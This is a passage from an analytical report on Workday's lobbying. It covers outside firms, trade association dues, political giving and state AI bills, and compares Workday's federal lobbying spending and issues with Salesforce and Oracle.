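The three payments add up to $100,000, but this is not Workday's total spending on outside firms for the year because it leaves out any other payments, including those to Invariant if Workday was its client. Workday's in-house totals should already include all of these fees.

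### How much of the hired work is about selling software

Workday's outside firms worked mainly on policy until 2023. APCO lobbied on data transfers and patents, and Monument lobbied mostly on bills about AI, privacy and cybersecurity. Monument also did some work on IT modernization and with the GSA, but its bill list contains little about government contracts.

Since then, more of the outside firms' lobbying has been about the government as a customer. The payment that probably went to Adams and Reese was almost entirely for lobbying on procurement. Two of Hilltop's three pages in mid-2026 mention IT modernization, and only one mentions AI, without citing a bill or proposed rule. The descriptions of the three payments in 2025 don't mention privacy, and only one mentions AI, as part of making government more efficient.

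Invariant is the main exception, because two of its four pages are about AI and privacy. If Workday was the client, it was still paying for a good deal of policy work in late 2025. It is impossible to say whether Workday spent more on policy or sales without knowing Invariant's fees.

The shift fits Workday's business plans. Lynn Martin, who runs its federal business, said in May 2026 that the company had spent just over two years preparing for a "pivotal" moment in the federal market. In Washington Technology's *Workday bets big on federal HR overhaul* (2026), she pointed to the alignment of policy, technology and the administration's priorities. That preparation would have begun a few months after Workday hired Adams and Reese.

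Workday's sales and lobbying also overlap in Virginia. One of its registered lobbyists there in 2025 was an account executive whose stated subject was "software and technology sales", according to *WorkDay Inc*, a page from VPAP, a nonprofit that tracks money in Virginia politics.

### Trade association dues

Trade associations tell their members what part of their dues went to lobbying or political work, because companies cannot deduct that part from their taxes. Workday publishes these amounts for 14 US associations.

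| Association | Non-deductible amount, 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Business Software Alliance (BSA) | $115,000 | 36.6% |
| Business Roundtable | $101,250 | 32.2% |
| Texas Association of Business | $25,000 | 8.0% |
| Alliance for Digital Innovation | $16,750 | 5.3% |
| Shared Services Leadership Coalition | $15,750 | 5.0% |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | $14,000 | 4.5% |
| U.S.-GCC Business Initiative | $10,500 | 3.3% |
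| U.S.-India Business Council | $10,000 | 3.2% |
| Six others | $5,911 | 1.9% |
| Total | $314,161 | 100% |

BSA and Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, account for more than two-thirds of the total. BSA is more relevant to Workday's AI and privacy work because it represents software companies and testified on the SECURE Data Act. Two other groups are more relevant to Workday's government sales. The Alliance for Digital Innovation promotes commercial technology in government, and the Shared Services Leadership Coalition wants agencies to share services such as payroll and accounting.

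The $314,161 covers only the non-deductible part of Workday's dues, which under the tax rules includes state lobbying and political spending as well as federal lobbying. Much of the money for the Texas Association of Business may therefore have paid for work in Texas. TechCA and the Texas IT Caucus are listed at $0, which means only that none of Workday's payments to them counted as non-deductible.

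Adding this amount to the spending in Workday's LDA reports would count the federal part of the dues twice. Subtracting it would also be wrong, because some of the money was probably never in those reports.

Workday separately gave $95,000 to three social welfare organizations, which are nonprofits allowed to lobby. The Cross-Border Data Forum received $55,000, the Ripon Society $35,000 and Engine $5,000. These amounts are the full contributions, so they may include money unrelated to lobbying.

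The shareholder who calculated Workday's lobbying spending for 2020–2023 complained that the company did not disclose its payments to trade associations. The shareholder's proposal, which PRI reproduces, also objected that Business Roundtable and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had opposed climate disclosure rules while Workday publicly supported action on climate change. Workday says that when an association's position on a key issue differs significantly from its own, it tries to bring the two positions closer together. It does not say which associations it has done this with.

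### Political giving and state lobbying

Workday has no political action committee, a fund that companies use to collect employees' donations for candidates. It says it does not give corporate money to candidates, parties, super PACs or ballot measure campaigns. But in 2025 it gave $100,000 each to the Democratic Governors Association and the Republican Governors Association, which work to elect governors. Workday requires both groups to put its money in operating accounts and not use it for campaigns, though this could still free up other money for campaigns.

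Workday has also promoted its own model for AI legislation in the states, where the LDA does not cover lobbying. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* found that bills from California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington in early 2024 contained language closely resembling Workday's confidential draft. A key provision would limit the rules to AI tools designed or modified to be the "controlling factor" in decisions such as hiring. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law", because employers could avoid the rules by saying that a person made the final decision. Critics also objected that the model did not provide for independent audits or let workers sue. Workday replied that the law should treat decisions controlled by AI differently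 from those where an informed person remains in control and accountable. It defended companies' own impact assessments as a "tried and tested tool" and said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island.

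## How Workday's spending compares with other enterprise software companies

Workday spends much less on federal lobbying than Salesforce or Oracle. Workday reported $300,000 for the first quarter of 2026, while Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, reported $1.22 million. Oracle, which sells databases, cloud computing, and HR and finance software, reported $2.32 million for the fourth quarter of 2025.

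All of these figures are in-house expenses reported on Form LD-2. To compare the companies fairly, it is also necessary to use the same calendar period for each company and the latest version of each report, without adding outside firms' income.

### Totals for 2025 and early 2026

The table gives each company's in-house total by quarter.

| Company | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Full year 2025 | Q1 2026 |
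|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $2,070,000 | $2,520,000 | $2,310,000 | $2,320,000 | $9,220,000 | Gap |
| Salesforce | $980,000 | $1,390,000 | $760,000 | $750,000 | $3,880,000 | $1,220,000 |
| Workday | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap, probably below $2.1 million | $300,000 |
| SAP, ServiceNow, Intuit, ADP | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |

Oracle's fourth-quarter amount comes from its own report, signed on January 20, 2026. The amounts for the first three quarters come from Quiver Quantitative. They are almost certainly in-house totals too, since they are close to the fourth-quarter amount and the accompanying descriptions largely match the wording of Oracle's report. Salesforce's quarterly amounts come from Legis1 (2026), a service that summarizes lobbying filings.

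Congress.wiki lists Workday's spending as $2.1 million, which is best treated as an upper limit because it probably counts two quarters twice. Four quarters at the early 2026 rate would total $1.2 million. On these figures, Salesforce spent roughly two to three times as much as Workday in 2025, and Oracle spent four to eight times as much.

Workday calculates its total using Method A, but the methods Oracle and Salesforce use are unconfirmed. If either company uses Method C, its total includes state lobbying and overstates its federal spending compared with Workday's. This probably wouldn't change the order, because state lobbying and other extra costs would have to make up almost half of Salesforce's total, and more than three-quarters of Oracle's, to bring either down to $2.1 million.

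Comparing companies on a single quarter can be misleading. Salesforce, for example, spent almost twice as much in the second quarter of 2025 as in the third. Its second-quarter report has a page on the tax provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (H.R. 1), the tax and spending bill then before Congress, and lobbying on that bill may explain some of the difference. A large payment of trade association dues could also have contributed.

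*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft spent $9.36 million on lobbying in 2025. Microsoft is a poor benchmark for Workday because its business is far broader. But Oracle spent only $140,000 less than Microsoft, even after cutting its spending slightly from 2024.

### Which Salesforce figure stands for early 2026

Salesforce has disclosed three different lobbying totals for the first quarter of 2026. Its April 23 report, which lists the issues it lobbied on, put the total at $1.05 million, and an amendment to that report changed it to $1.01 million. Legis1's *Salesforce Amends First Quarter Lobbying Disclosure, Spending $1.22M* (2026) reports that Salesforce signed another amendment on April 30, for $1.22 million.

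Salesforce's spending for the quarter was $1.22 million, unless the company has amended its report again. Legis1 puts it at $2.27 million, but that total counts the same three months twice by adding the $1.05 million and $1.22 million figures.

Legis1 found no issues or bills in either amendment, so the latest version gives the right amount but not what Salesforce lobbied on. The $1.05 million version is the better source for that.

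Salesforce seems to amend its reports often. Legis1 counts 14 disclosures totaling $14.41 million in the 12 months to April 30, 2026, a period with only four quarterly deadlines. The disclosures average about $1 million each, which is too much for reports from outside firms, so most are probably repeated versions of Salesforce's own reports. The latest known amounts for those four quarters add up to $4.12 million.

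This also makes the 2025 total less certain. Legis1 labels the $980,000 for the first quarter as the "original report", so Salesforce may have changed it later. The three versions for early 2026 differ by up to $210,000. An error that large in every quarter of 2025 would put Salesforce's total between $3.04 million and $4.72 million, which is still well above Workday's upper limit.

### Spending relative to revenue

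Oracle's revenue is about six times Workday's, so comparing their lobbying expenses in dollars partly reflects company size. Dividing those expenses by revenue corrects for this, although the companies' fiscal years cover different months. Workday (2026) reported revenue of $9.552 billion for the year that ended on January 31, 2026, which includes 11 months of 2025. Oracle (2025) reported $57.4 billion for the year that ended on May 31, 2025, which includes five months of 2025.

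| Company | Lobbying in 2025 | Annual revenue | Calculation | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $9,220,000 | $57,400 million | 9,220,000 ÷ 57,400 | $161 |
| Workday, at the early 2026 rate | $1,200,000 | $9,552 million | 1,200,000 ÷ 9,552 | $126 |
| Workday, at the upper limit | $2,100,000 | $9,552 million | 2,100,000 ÷ 9,552 | $220 |
| Salesforce | $3,880,000 | Gap | Gap | Gap |

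Workday's rank could change. In dollars it is clearly last of the three, but relative to revenue it is close to Oracle and may be ahead. The two would be level if Workday had spent about $1.53 million in 2025:

$161 × 9,552 ≈ $1.53 million

The mismatch in fiscal years probably makes Oracle's ratio too high. Oracle's revenue was growing, by 11% in the last quarter of that fiscal year, so it probably took in more than $57.4 billion in calendar 2025. With 10% more revenue, Oracle's ratio would fall to $146, and Workday would have matched it by spending only about $1.39 million. Workday's actual total could plausibly be above or below that.

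If Salesforce's revenue was more than about $30.9 billion, Salesforce spent less on lobbying per dollar of revenue than Workday did, even using the lower estimate of $1.2 million for Workday's spending.

None of these ratios is more than about two cents per $100 of revenue. Oracle likewise called its political and lobbying expenses "immaterial" next to its total operating costs in its report on its political activity in 2024. The ratios compare federal lobbying with worldwide revenue, so a company that earns more of its money abroad will look less active than it is.

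### Which issues the companies list

All three companies lobby on AI, privacy and federal IT, but their other subjects differ.

| Subject | Workday, first half of 2026 | Salesforce, mid-2025 to early 2026 | Oracle, late 2025 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Risk framework for agencies, Great American AI Act draft | Risk evaluation, accountability, trust | Research, chips, export controls, data centers |
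| Privacy | General privacy, SECURE Data Act | National consumer privacy standard | Consumer and health data, SECURE Data Act |
| Workforce | National labor data, job training | Workforce development, as part of AI | Science and technology education, professional development |
| Immigration | None | High-skilled immigration | None |
| Tax | None | Deductions for research costs | Corporate and international tax, in the third quarter of 2025 |
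| Government sales | IT modernization, procurement, defense and intelligence | IT modernization | IT modernization, procurement, defense, health records |

Workday, Oracle and Salesforce all lobby on AI, but Oracle's AI issues differ from Workday's. Oracle mentioned AI on 10 of the 14 pages of its report for the second quarter of 2026, mostly in connection with the computing business. It listed the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act, the Remote Access Security Act and a bill on electricity costs, as well as executive orders on exporting American AI technology and on faster permits for data centers. It did not name H.R. 8819 or the Great American AI Act, the two AI measures in Workday's report for the same quarter. Salesforce's AI lobbying seems closer to Workday's, since it covers risk, accountability and the workforce.

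Oracle and Workday had two bills in common that quarter: the SECURE Data Act and the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. Oracle listed the SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill, on its health page next to health data, while Workday listed it under science and technology. Although Oracle's budget was much larger, each company named eight bills, counting House and Senate versions of the same bill once. Oracle also named several executive orders.

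Salesforce named fewer bills. In the second quarter of 2025 it listed H.R. 1, the Remote Access Security Act and the Open App Markets Act. The next quarter it added the Fix Our Forests Act and a defense authorization bill, according to Legis1. Its issue list for early 2026 has three broad subjects: AI, digital trade and export controls, and high-skilled immigration.

Workday is the only one of the three that lists national labor data. It no longer lists high-skilled immigration, while Salesforce still does. Workday's 2024 and 2026 reports don't mention tax. Oracle and Salesforce both lobbied on H.R. 1 in 2025. Oracle's lobbying on the bill covered corporate and international tax, according to Quiver Quantitative. Salesforce lobbied on how quickly companies can deduct research costs, a subject in nearly all of its in-house reports since early 2024.

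A company's published priorities can leave out subjects it lobbies on. Salesforce's *U.S. Political Engagement Report* (2026) lists eight policy priorities, which Salesforce calls a selection. They include AI, privacy and the "Future of Work", but not tax or immigration.

Government sales matter to Workday, Salesforce and Oracle. Salesforce won a $5.6 billion Army contract in January 2026, and much of Oracle's lobbying concerns electronic health records for veterans, the military and the Indian Health Service. Workday has a narrower interest in the software agencies use to manage their staff and money. In early 2026 it reported contacting the Office of Personnel Management and the General Services Administration. Oracle reported contacting both in late 2025 but neither in early 2026, though it may still have held ordinary sales meetings with their career staff.

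### What the count of AI lobbyists measures

Two of the companies without confirmed spending, Intuit and SAP, appear in *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a count of AI lobbyists by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate AI. The report found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI issues at least once in 2025, or 26% of that year's 13,699 federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Growth in their number slowed from 66% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and 15% in 2025.

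Lobbying reports have no general issue code for AI, so Tanglis and O'Grady searched the reports' free-text descriptions for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers and related terms such as "facial recognition". About 90% of the lobbyists they counted for 2025 matched the search for AI itself. Someone who lobbied for several clients, or in several quarters, counts once in the yearly total.

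They also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five AI clients counts five times. The number of pairings rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. The table shows how many AI lobbyists some of the companies had in 2025, including lobbyists at outside firms.

| Company | AI lobbyists, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 63 |
| Intuit | 51 |
| SAP America | 32 |
| Oracle | 30 |

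Workday, Salesforce, ServiceNow and ADP are not on the published list of the biggest clients, all of which had at least 28 lobbyists. In the software and services industry, 200 companies had 1,448 AI lobbyists, or about seven each. A similar count for Workday in the first half of 2026 would include at least three people: Matthew Pincus and John Erick Mitchell on its own staff, and Erin Siefring at Hilltop Advocacy.

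These numbers measure mentions of AI and are a poor measure of effort. A lobbyist who listed AI once, among ten other subjects, counts as much as one who worked on nothing else all year. The numbers don't track spending either. Oracle spent almost as much as Microsoft in 2025 but had fewer than half as many AI lobbyists. Oracle's own fourth-quarter report lists only seven people, so most of its 30 probably worked for outside firms.

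A keyword search also misses lobbyists who describe their work in other words. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of data center lobbying that a filer calls "energy infrastructure". A repeat of the count for early 2026 that used only the latest version of each report would also miss Salesforce's in-house lobbyists for that quarter, because the $1.22 million amendment lists no issues.

Counting lobbyists by client also leaves out those who represent a company through its trade associations. Workday pays dues to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had 91 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, more than any other client, and to Business Roundtable, which had 42.
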